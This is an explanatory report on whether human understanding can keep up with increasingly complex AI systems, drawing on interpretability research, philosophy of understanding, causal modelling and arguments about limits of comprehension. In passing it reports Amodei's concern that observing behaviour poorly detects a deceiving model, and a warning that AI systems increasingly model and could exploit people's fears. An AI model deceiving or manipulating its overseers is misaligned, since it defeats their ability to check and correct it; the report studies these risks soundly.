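# Whether human understanding can keep pace with the complexity of AI systems

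## What it means to understand an AI system

Most current AI systems, including chatbots, image classifiers and the programs that play Go, are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by a computer working through examples rather than chosen by an engineer. A company can therefore build, test and sell a network without anyone on its staff being able to explain why it gives a particular answer. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). Ganguli (2026) writes in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* that researchers have barely any scientific understanding of what these systems can do or where they fail.

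Researchers disagree about whether human understanding can keep pace as AI systems grow, partly because they mean different things by "understand" and "complex".

### How engineers train a neural network

Supervised learning is the simplest case, and *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes it step by step. Researchers collect pairs, such as a picture of an animal and the animal's name. They choose an architecture, which fixes how many neurons the network has and which neurons feed into which. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function that acts as a threshold. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. The learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering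 each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then adjusts the weight in that direction.

A network with a single weight illustrates how training works. Suppose the output is *w* times the input, *w* starts at 1, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. The output is 2, so the squared loss is (6 − 2)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. After repeated steps, *w* settles at 3. Real training does the same for millions or billions of weights at once. Researchers then test the network on examples they held back, and if it does badly, they change the settings and train again.

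The large language models behind chatbots learn by the same sort of correction, where the right answer is the next word of a text. Ganguli estimates that the training text contains around ten trillion words. Developers then put the models through further rounds of training.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. They understand that code and teach it to students, and they can inspect every weight and operation in the trained network. But beyond pointing to the weights, they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, or how a Go program chooses one move over another.

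They argue that understanding depends on whether a shorter account exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any handful of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Image recognition seems more like Go. Much of what people know about balloons, for example, is miscellaneous facts (they are rubber or foil, and often held by a child or a clown) that can't be derived from a general principle. At the time, researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

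Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal parts how it produces its outputs, has advanced since Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019. But their standard for success is still hard to meet. They argue that if people had a good intermediate language for describing networks, engineers could write a strong Go program directly, without training.

One paper treats the training procedure as the part that people do understand. Stein and Raidl are less sure. In their account, people do not know which patterns in the world the finished network relies on, or how training led it to rely on them. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each update affects the next, and the whole course of training depends on the particular data. Even designers with full access to the process are surprised by phenomena such as grokking, in which a network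 that seemed only to have memorised its examples begins, long afterwards, to handle new ones. The two papers are compatible, because a person can know a short rule and still have little idea what applying it a billion times will produce. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person cannot know all the steps that matter in it.

### Predicting, describing, explaining, understanding

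A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is on the way. Anyone who keeps a record of readings and weather can predict storms from the needle without knowing what moves it. But forcing the needle back up with a finger won't stop the storm, because it doesn't change the air pressure, which drives both the needle and the weather.

This report distinguishes between predicting, describing, explaining and understanding a system, which people often conflate in everyday speech. A person predicts a system when she can say what it will do next. She describes it when she reports what it contains or what it has done, so a printout of every weight is a complete description. An explanation gives the reason something happened, as when a fall in air pressure explains both why a barometer's needle dropped and why the weather turned. A person understands a system when she grasps an explanation of it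 well enough to use it.

For most of the history of science, prediction and understanding came together. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose equations predicted the shape of the nerve impulse and showed that it was produced by a fast flow of sodium in and a slow flow of potassium out. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the structures of proteins with very high accuracy but offers no comparable model that a person could keep in mind. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that even a hypothetical system with very great scientific impact would not satisfy scientists, because they also want understanding.

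Philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to understand why something happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an example from Bradford Skow in which someone knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because she has no idea how acid does that. Stephen Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. A cook who knows that onions are making her eyes water understands why they are watering, even if she knows no chemistry. It seems best to say that understanding comes in degrees and that the cook has a little of it.

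People's sense of how well they understand something is unreliable. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are often badly wrong.

### Causes and logic

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. A seeing question asks how likely a storm is, given that a barometer's needle is low (P(storm | needle low)). A doing question asks how likely a storm is if somebody sets the needle low (P(storm | do(needle low)) in Pearl's notation). The seeing probability is high, while the doing probability is only the ordinary chance of a storm on any day. An imagining question asks how a past event would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's storm would still have come if the needle had jammed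 instead of falling.

Records of barometer readings and weather, however long, only let us predict one from the other. They are equally consistent with the needle's movement causing storms and with air pressure causing both. To tell which is true, we need an experiment or a prior assumption about what causes what. Causal knowledge is knowledge of what would happen if someone changed something, rather than of what usually occurs together. An intervention consists of setting one part of a system to a chosen value and observing what follows.

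The owner of a network that screens loan applications may see that it rejects most applicants from one district. To learn whether the district affects the decision, she has to change the district on the form and leave everything else the same. A counterfactual question is whether a particular applicant rejected yesterday would have got the loan with a different address. Networks are unusually convenient for answering such questions because an engineer can rerun yesterday's application with a new address, whereas nobody can rerun yesterday's weather. The engineer can also switch off an internal part of the network during the rerun.

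Logical reasoning can reveal consequences that nobody has observed, whereas rerunning gives answers one at a time. Suppose a person knows that air pressure moves a barometer's needle and that pressure drops with height. She can work out that a barometer at the top of a mountain will point towards "storm" under a clear sky before anyone has climbed up to look. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, holds that the right sort of deductive argument can represent a causal process, so that seeing why the conclusion must follow is a way of seeing why the effect must occur. Deduction depends on its premises, so if she is wrong about what moves the needle, flawless logic will still lead her to a wrong prediction.

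### Tests of understanding

Since feelings mislead, a test of understanding has to look at what people can do. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists when they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. In his account, they understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* gives both criteria in full.

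The clause about calculation matters a great deal for AI. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do the exact calculation by running the network, which gives its output but requires no understanding. A person who understood the network could predict roughly what it would do before running it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats de Regt's account as complementary to Daniel Wilkenfeld's, on which understanding is a compression of information. The two fit together because a person with a compressed account of the network can make rough predictions without the full calculation.

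Alison Hills argues in "Understanding Why" (2016) that understanding requires what she calls cognitive control. Someone may believe on a friend's word that giving to charity is right because people owe help to the very needy, yet barely grasp how the two claims connect. To understand why giving is right, she must be able to use that connection to draw further inferences. Similarly, the car mechanic described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can make sense of engines she has never seen and anticipate whether and how changing one part will affect the others.

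These accounts suggest four practical tests of understanding: whether a person can predict the effect of a change, find a fault, repair it, and teach someone else how the system works.

A person can pass each test without understanding the system. A heavy user of a chatbot may predict its answers by feel, much as a chicken-sexer sorts chicks correctly without being able to say how, so the prediction test needs to use an unfamiliar change. Engineers can often repair a network by training it on more examples, which may remove the fault without showing them where it came from. Teaching is even harder to judge. Myles Burnyeat argued that a person can tell someone the time of a train but cannot pass on her understanding just by putting it into words. Grimm disagrees, arguing that a latecomer who says "traffic" passes on an understanding of why he is late, provided the listener has the right background.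 On either view, teaching should be judged by whether the pupil can now pass the other tests.

De Regt's *Scientific understanding truth or dare* identifies understanding with a skill, the ability to use a theory to generate predictions, and does not require the theory to be true. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story might then count as providing understanding. This is a serious worry for AI, because it is easy to invent a plausible story about a network. But requiring the whole truth would be too strict. The ideal gas law ignores the long-range forces between molecules and still helps people understand gases because, as Strevens argues, those forces make no difference to the behaviour it explains. An explanation of a network may likewise leave out a great deal, as long as it is right about the causes that make a difference to the network's behaviour.

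On this reading, understanding an AI system means grasping why it behaves as it does. People show this understanding by predicting the effect of changes, spotting errors and explaining the system to others.

### What is complex, and who has to understand it

Complexity can mean the number of parts, but a jar of gas has far more parts than any network, and a few variables such as temperature and pressure describe it well. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to gas atoms being all alike and having short memories. The density of interactions also matters, since a part that affects thousands of others is hard to study alone. Another measure is description length, the size in bits of the shortest account that reproduces what a system does. A network with a billion parameters at sixteen bits each takes sixteen billion bits to write out, so the shortest account of its weights can be no longer than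 that. A much shorter one may exist, but no general method will find the shortest. Speed of change matters too, because a person may have only just understood a model when its developer replaces it. And where many AI agents act together, an observer may understand each of them and still fail to foresee what the group will do.

People also study these systems at different levels, and success at one level need not carry over to the next.

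| Level | Typical question | What a person who understands it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Why did this procedure and this data produce this network? | Foresee what other data would have produced |
| Internal mechanism | Which parts compute this answer, and how? | Say what switching off a part will do |
| Behaviour | When does the system do well, and when does it fail? | Name untried inputs on which it will fail |
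| Effects on society | What changes once many people rely on it? | Say how a change in its use would alter those effects |

It also matters whose understanding is meant. Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to do the grasping first-hand, whereas De Regt's criterion refers to scientists in a given context, and so to the standards of a community. Probably no single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet the manufacturer's staff can together trace a fault and repair it. In this sense, a community understands a system when its members can jointly pass the tests and combine their separate answers. Correct explanations that nobody has read would not qualify. How far such collective knowledge extends is an empirical question.

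People who accept these definitions draw different conclusions from them. Some hold that human insight, meaning causal knowledge combined with logical reasoning, must grow to match the systems. Others hold that human insight has a limit and that AI will exceed it. Others think people can safely use a system they do not understand if thorough testing shows that it performs reliably. Some conclude that developers should slow AI down until understanding catches up.

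## The proposal that human insight must grow with AI

No single author has set out the full case that human insight must grow to match AI. Its parts lie scattered across an engineer's report of 1962, a Club of Rome study of 1979, the writings of the German philosopher Klaus Mainzer, and recent warnings from people inside AI companies. Put together, they make an argument of this form:

1. People must answer for what AI systems do.
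2. To answer for a system, people need causal knowledge of it, because correlations fail when conditions change.
3. Causal models, joined with logical reasoning, can shrink a complex system to a size that people can handle.
4. People can raise their capacity to build and use such models.
5. So people must raise that capacity as AI grows.

The claim that people must answer for AI is normative, so no experiment could refute it. The claims that causal models reduce complexity and that human capacity can grow are factual and could turn out to be false. The claim that responsibility requires causal knowledge is partly factual and partly normative. Researchers can test whether correlations fail when conditions change, but how much a person should know before vouching for something depends on what others may fairly demand of her.

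The argument also assumes, without saying so, that AI systems will keep getting more complex, that present human capacity will fall short, and that nothing else, such as very thorough testing, can replace causal knowledge.

### The gap before AI

The worry that complexity will outgrow human understanding is older than modern neural networks. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote that population and output were growing quickly and that the complexity of people's problems was growing even faster. He was thinking of diplomats, scientists, lawyers and designers, and he doubted that native intelligence was what limited them. He pointed to four things that people could redesign: their physical tools, the language and concepts they think with, their methods, and their training.

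He reasoned that the human mind can only take small steps, and that people solve large problems because tools and methods break them into steps of that size. He imagined an architect at a screen three feet across, sketching a building on a hillside while a computer keeps track of the consequences. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect has not done the geometry, but he now knows one effect of his design and can move the window.

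In *No Limits to Learning*, a report to the Club of Rome, Botkin, Elmandjra and Malitza (1979) defined the "human gap" as the distance between growing complexity and people's capacity to cope with it. They argued that earlier generations had mostly faced the complexity of nature, whereas people now created most of the complexity they faced. Their examples were energy, weapons and population, but the diagnosis also applies to AI.

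Botkin and colleagues distinguish maintenance learning, in which people acquire fixed rules for familiar situations, from innovative learning, in which they rethink the problem itself. Societies have usually turned to innovative learning only after a shock such as a shortage or a catastrophe. Botkin and colleagues object that a shock might be fatal, or might come after the best options have gone. They therefore ask people to anticipate dangers and learn about them before events make it necessary. On this view, it would be a bad plan to wait for a serious accident to show how an AI system works.

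In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) applies Engelbart's ideas and the human gap to AI, and adds a reason the gap might reinforce itself. Koon expects three conditions together to push people to defer to machines on decisions of all kinds: life is getting more complicated, AI is getting better at making decisions while human cognition has biological limits, and opaque models give recommendations without reasoning that a person could challenge. People who defer get less practice at the reasoning they would need to make those decisions themselves.

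### Answering for a system

Botkin and colleagues retell an old British story about a railwayman who retires after thirty years of faultless service. At his farewell party he asks his colleagues why he had to hit the wheels with a hammer whenever a train stopped, and none of them knows. The tapping tests for cracks, because a cracked wheel rings dully. A man who doesn't know that will hit every wheel exactly as the rules require and let the cracked ones through. Even if he had noticed that wheels that ring dully tend to fail, he couldn't say whether the pattern would hold for wheels made of a new alloy.

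*Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI") (Mainzer, 2025) argues that machine learning has a similar weakness. Statistical learning assumes that all the examples come from the same probability distribution, and the regularities an algorithm finds depend on that distribution alone. When a hospital changes its scanners or a bank starts lending in another country, the distribution shifts, and nobody can tell from the old data which regularities will still hold. A causal model includes assumptions about what produces the data, such as the laws of physics or of cell growth, and researchers can test those assumptions by experiment.

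Mainzer traces the dispute back to the eighteenth century. David Hume thought that people associate lightning with thunder only out of habit. Immanuel Kant thought that people could form hypotheses about causes and test them. Mainzer sides with Kant and holds that statistical learning without causal knowledge of the field is blind, no matter how much data and computing power it uses.

Mainzer (2020) writes in *Artificial intelligence* that questions of responsibility depend on causes, but a large network has so many parameters that nobody may be able to identify the local causes of a given result. He mentions self-driving cars and medicine as areas where courts and ethicists will need to know these causes. Mainzer wants engineers to combine machine learning with causal learning and with proof assistants, programs that help people construct formal proofs and check every step. He points out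 that ordinary testing reveals only the errors that testers happen to find.

Most of this is advice about machines, though. Mainzer wants AI systems that learn causes, and c:o/re's *Professor Klaus Mainzer on Complexity*, a summary of a lecture he gave in Aachen, describes causal learning as a first step from weak AI to strong AI. That is a reason for someone or something to have causal knowledge, but it doesn't follow that people must have it. He also wrote that ChatGPT could not do the simplest mathematics and that logical and causal thinking were foreign to it. The mathematical claim is out of date, since leading models now solve research-level problems. If machines also come to reason well about causes, the case for human insight will have to rest on responsibility, because whoever approves a loan or an operation must still be able to explain the decision.

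Dario Amodei makes the point about responsibility from inside the industry in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which rules out systems whose reasons nobody can see. He also thinks that watching how a model behaves is a poor way to check for deception, and compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He expects AI systems to become central to the economy and to national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". A person could avoid total ignorance and still fail most of the tests of understanding, so Amodei's statement supports a weaker duty than the proposal asserts.

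### How causal structure shrinks a problem

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so causal knowledge of a large system helps them only if it can be expressed in a few ideas.

If twenty dominoes stand in a row on an unsteady table, each may fall or stay standing, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns. Someone who knew nothing about how dominoes work would need a probability for every pattern. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, she can work out the last one from the others, which leaves 1,048,575 numbers.

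Now suppose she knows that whether a domino falls depends only on the one before it. She needs one number for the first domino, the chance that it falls. She needs two for each of the other nineteen, the chance that it falls if the one before it fell and the chance if the one before it did not. That makes 1 + (19 × 2) = 39 numbers.

She can then reason from those 39 numbers to cases she has never observed. If each domino falls 98 times in 100 when the one before it does, and never otherwise, the last will fall about 68 times in 100 (0.98¹⁹) when the first does.

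She needs so few numbers because most dominoes don't affect each other directly. She would still need only 39 if she reversed cause and effect and predicted each domino from the one after it. The direction matters once somebody intervenes. If she holds the tenth domino upright, she throws away the two numbers for that domino and keeps the other 37. The first nine fall or stand as they would have anyway, and the eleventh now has a standing neighbour. Someone using the backward model would wrongly conclude that holding up the tenth domino helps keep the ninth up.

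The saving shrinks quickly as variables gain more causes. A yes/no variable with *k* yes/no causes needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of the causes, so five causes take 32 numbers and ten take 1,024. If we replace the last domino with a lamp wired to all nineteen others, the lamp alone needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 numbers, which brings the total to 524,325. If every variable depends on all the ones before it, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575, the same as for the table that the causal model was supposed to replace.

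Sometimes a short logical rule is enough. If the lamp lights whenever at least one domino falls, that rule replaces all 524,288 numbers. This is probably the best reason to combine causal models with logic, as the proposal does, but it only works where a short rule exists.

Neural networks are hard to understand even though each neuron follows a short rule. An engineer who has the weights already has an exact and compact causal model of every part, but these models do not combine into a short account of the whole. For human insight, she would need a coarser model in which a few variables stand for many neurons and still predict the effects of interventions. She cannot tell from the neurons' arithmetic whether such a model exists.

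Engelbart suggested that a computer could store a structure too complex for anyone to take in, and display a comprehensible picture of whichever aspect a person wanted to see. This reduces how much the person has to hold in mind at once. They still have to know which picture to ask for, and a part of a network that looks simple on its own may behave differently when the rest of the network is active.

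### The levers and their speed

Proposals for raising human capacity differ a great deal in how soon they could make a difference.

| Lever | What people would do | How soon it could act |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Teach people to anticipate problems and take part in decisions (Botkin and colleagues) | A child who starts school in 2026 could finish a doctorate in the mid-2040s; adult courses take months or years |
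| Tools | Build displays and methods that split problems into small steps (Engelbart), or instruments for looking inside models (Amodei) | Engelbart expected visible gains within about a year; Amodei bet on reliable instruments within five to ten years |
| Research staff | Move more scientists, especially neuroscientists, into interpretability (Amodei) | Probably months for people who switch fields, and years for new graduates |
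| Institutions | Certify AI programs (Mainzer); make companies disclose their safety practices and restrict chip exports (Amodei) | As long as lawmaking takes; Amodei thought export controls could gain one or two years |
| Biological enhancement | Raise mental capacity with drugs, brain implants or embryo selection | Probably many years of trials for drugs and implants, and at least two decades for embryo selection |

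Education is slow, and courses in critical thinking may bring only moderate or inconsistent gains, as Koon (2025) notes in *Creating "Full-Stack" Hybrid Reasoning Systems that Prioritize and Enhance Human Intelligence*. Students often learn the skills years before they need them, then struggle to apply them to problems unlike the exercises. Koon would rather help people while they are reasoning. An AI tool would offer evidence for and against a person's own hypothesis and leave the conclusion to her, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. This would help much sooner than schooling, provided that people use the tools to think and don't simply ask for the answer.

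Institutions mostly help by giving interpretability research more time or by directing effort toward it. Amodei did not want the law to require inspections of a model's internals yet, because it wasn't clear what those inspections should cover. He preferred that companies disclose how they test their models, so that they could learn from one another. He supported export controls on the grounds that a country with a clear lead in AI could give up some of that lead to wait for interpretability to mature.

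People can use tools to build better tools, an advantage the other levers mostly lack. Engelbart proposed that a group of four to six people develop ways to make themselves better programmers, then use each improvement to produce the next. He suggested judging them by how quickly they could understand a complex existing program and find its flaws, which is close to the fault-finding test of understanding. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they were to bring in more formal science.

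This compounding matters because a single improvement can't keep up with something that keeps growing. If the complexity of AI systems doubled every year, a tool that doubled what researchers could grasp would offset one year of growth.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, observed in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. In June 2026 he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published "A narrowing window to understand AI" in *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they warn that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that people's understanding of AI is shrinking while AI systems get better at modelling people, including their fears, uncertainty and need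 to belong.

Both developments would make the proposal harder to carry out. Lillicrap and Kording could at least understand the code that trains a network, but people may lose that understanding too if AI systems write the code. An examiner will also learn less from questioning a model that can predict what she hopes to hear. If the opportunity to understand AI really is shrinking, research on understanding it will achieve more now than in a few years.

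### From "must" to "can"

People normally have a duty to do something only if they can do it, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". The claim that people can increase their capacity to understand AI therefore needs its own evidence, because an urgent need to do so doesn't show that they can.

In his foreword to *No Limits to Learning*, Aurelio Peccei, the president of the Club of Rome, came close to confusing what people must do with what they can do. He wrote that a hopeful answer requires the assumption that people have untapped resources, and conceded that this might seem far-fetched. He then argued that people must draw on these resources because there was no other way to turn the world situation around, but this does not show that they can.

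As evidence, Botkin and colleagues argue in the report that society wastes human potential on a vast scale, for example through illiteracy and the exclusion of women, and they conclude that there are "virtually no limits to learning". The waste shows that most people could learn far more than they do, but not that the specialists who would have to explain neural networks have the same room to improve, let alone that the room is unlimited.

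What people could learn also differs from what societies will arrange for them to learn. An article in the Club of Rome's *Learning for change* series calls the path that the 1979 report recommended "often the road not taken". Forty-five years after the report, the Club's *No Limits to Hope* renewed the call for a worldwide change in education.

Engelbart's case is stronger because he made predictions. He saw no reason why intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as travel had since the days of the horse and the sailing ship. The interactive screens and pointing devices he described are now on most office desks, so he was right that engineers could build them. It is much more doubtful that comprehension has improved nearly as much as travel did. Koon, writing 63 years later, still describes the gap as widening.

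The premise that capacity can rise is also too weak for the conclusion, which requires it to rise as fast as AI advances. Amodei's own dates show why the speed matters. He thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, just in time for such systems. But he said he would bet on a dependable way of diagnosing even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If the powerful systems arrived in 2027 and the diagnosis in 2030, people would live for three years with systems they could not properly check. The one or two years he hoped to gain from export controls would not cover that gap.

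None of this defeats the proposal, but it changes what follows from it. Amodei says the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability lets people find more of a model's faults. People therefore have good reason to improve their understanding as much as they can, even if there turn out to be formal limits on what anyone can explain. Where that isn't enough, the first two premises still apply. If people must answer for an AI system, and can't do so without causal knowledge that they won't have in time, they shouldn't yet put the system in charge of mortgages or medical treatment. The argument therefore supports either understanding these systems better or holding them back. Amodei seems to have moved some way towards the second option, since in September 2026 he called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of their progress.

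## The view that AI will exceed what people can understand

The proposal that human insight must grow with AI works only if people's capacity to understand can keep rising. If that capacity has a limit, teaching and better tools can only bring people up to it, and AI may go beyond it. Some philosophers argue that the nature of minds imposes such a limit. Others point to mathematics and engineering, where people already rely on results and machines they can't follow. A few computer scientists have tried to prove that a limit exists.

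### Limits built into a mind

Rats can learn complicated mazes, but the linguist Noam Chomsky observes that no rat will master one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the concept of a prime. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguished problems, which people have some idea how to attack, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when people first raised them. He thinks people face mysteries for the same reason that rats do. A child can learn a grammar from a modest number of sentences because her mind favours some hypotheses and ignores others, but a mind built that way will miss any answer that lies among the hypotheses it ignores.

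The philosopher Colin McGinn defined this idea in "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. The property may still be natural, and another type of mind may grasp it easily. McGinn's example was whatever property links the brain to consciousness. People know consciousness through introspection and the brain through their senses, and he argued that neither can reveal the link.

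Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey is not baffled by electrons, because it can't ask about them. People can ask why a Go program chose a move, which suggests they have at least some of the concepts they need. This is weak evidence, though, since Chomsky's mysteries are also questions people can put into words.

Engineers can inspect every step of a neural network's arithmetic, so neural networks are not an obvious case of cognitive closure. Closure might still arise at a higher level if a network sorted the world into categories that people could never form, but such categories would be hard to tell from merely unfamiliar ones.

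Paul Humphreys's account fits networks better because it also covers processes that are too long to follow. In "The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods" (2009), he calls epistemic opacity essential when a person's own nature prevents her from knowing all the steps that matter. A student can overcome the opacity of a short program by reading it, but nobody lives long enough to follow every multiplication in a large climate simulation.

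If most of the multiplications don't affect the result a person cares about, they can skip those steps without missing anything that matters.

Stein and Raidl suggest that some of the opacity of training may be irreducible, because removing its sources would produce a different kind of learning. They compare sensitivity to the starting weights with a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny difference decides which side it rolls down. Someone who can't predict the side may still understand why the ball rolls, so this kind of opacity limits detailed prediction more than it limits explanation.

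### True, but nobody knows why

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In a 2006 essay, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz took such proofs as a sign that even when mathematicians can establish what is true, "we're less and less able to understand why". He expected the same to happen in physics, and later in biology and the social sciences. The science writer John Horgan discusses the essay in a column that borrows its title, *The End of Insight*.

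In 2011 Strogatz told the journalist Farhad Manjoo that problems at the frontier of science, such as those about the brain or the economy, involve hundreds of billions of things, and that people are not very good at thinking about such numbers. He was more hopeful in 2018, after Google's AlphaZero beat the leading chess program. He wrote that machines might explain their reasoning and begin "a new era of insight". But he expected that era to be short, and thought people would then be spectators of discoveries they couldn't understand.

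By November 2026 he was talking more about what mathematicians stand to lose. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Wird Mathematik überflüssig?* (2026) ("Is mathematics becoming superfluous?"), he said that many of them feel immense grief, because they value the years of working together on a problem as well as the answer. He would still advise young people to study mathematics, even if AI soon does it better in every respect.

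The clearest example of what Strogatz feared came the same month, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how the prime numbers are spread out. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis.

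James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge himself admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". Reading the proof at one line a second, day and night, would take 197 days.

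People now have excellent reason to believe the hypothesis but cannot say why it is true, which is the situation Strogatz described. However, Maynard used the word "yet", and he was speaking within weeks of the proof's release. Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and mathematicians have often found shorter proofs of results whose first proofs were long and ugly.

People may also neglect the work of understanding even when they could do it. A mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* that the profession has come to give more prestige to proofs than to understanding them, so understanding could vanish once AI supplies the proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers containing results from an internal model. Some contain mistakes, and people still need to find time to read the rest.

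Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist who was once Strogatz's doctoral student, made a similar argument about engineering in *Overcomplicated* (2016). Engineers add to old systems instead of replacing them, connect them to other systems, and write special rules for rare cases. Each addition is sensible, but together they may produce a system that even its builders don't understand. He advised people to study such systems as biologists study organisms, by collecting oddities such as glitches, which often reveal how a system really works.

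Ten years later, Arbesman still believes that there are "profound limits to our brains" in handling certain kinds of complexity. He is pleased that Anthropic's researchers now study language models with methods like those of biology. To illustrate the present situation, he quotes a Reddit post from someone whose company had handed its programming to AI agents. A year later the code was about three times as large, and nobody could explain how most of it worked. This is one anonymous anecdote about a company that stopped trying to understand its code, so it doesn't show that people were unable to understand it.

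Arbesman has become less sure how people should feel about AI exceeding their understanding. He once suggested *naches*, a Yiddish word for the pride parents take in their children's achievements. People could take the same pride in their machines' discoveries, even if they couldn't understand them. Arbesman recalls that Strogatz was unimpressed, and now thinks he himself may have been "too glib".

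### Accurate or comprehensible

Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to show in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some AI systems are impossible to understand. People's failures to understand particular systems can't prove this, however many there are. He calls an AI unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

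His example is a network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. Listing every fact and every weight would only reproduce the network. Naming just the two most important facts would leave out the other 98, which also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

When a system scores an applicant on a hundred facts, two of them might still decide the result. Suppose her income and debts alone leave her 25 points short of the pass mark, and the other 98 facts together can never move a score by more than 10 points. Her income and debts then fully account for the refusal, because nothing else on the form could have changed it. Yampolskiy's argument works best where influence is spread evenly. If each of the hundred facts moves the score by about one point, naming any two of them explains almost nothing.

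Yampolskiy also argues that people would not understand some explanations even if an AI could state them. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) restates both claims and proposes measuring an algorithm's complexity by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it. But an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and nobody knows how to calculate the score a given concept requires.

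He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so people can never fully understand a mind that has many more. This may be true if full understanding means keeping track of every state. But astronomers understand why the Sun shines, even though it has far more possible states than a human mind.

In his mathematical argument, Yampolskiy treats explanation as a form of compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the whole model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. Some strings of digits can't be shortened without losing information, so some decisions will have no such explanation. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but he thinks it would then make worse decisions.

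### Too many functions for one page

Compression fails because there are far more functions than short descriptions. Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers. A function assigns a yes or no to each of the four pairs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Twenty yes/no questions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

A page of 2,000 characters at eight bits each holds 16,000 bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^16,000 strings of that length or shorter, which is one less than 2^16,001. Each can specify at most one function, so even if every string were a meaningful description, fewer than one function in 2^1,032,575 would have an exact description that fits on a page. For a typical function, no exact description is much shorter than the list of all 1,048,576 results, which fills about 66 pages.

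Allowing descriptions to contain some errors barely helps. A description that is right for 60 per cent of the inputs is only a little better than tossing a coin. For any given description, fewer than 2^1,018,116 functions match it on at least that share of inputs. All the one-page descriptions together therefore reach this accuracy for fewer than one function in 2^14,459.

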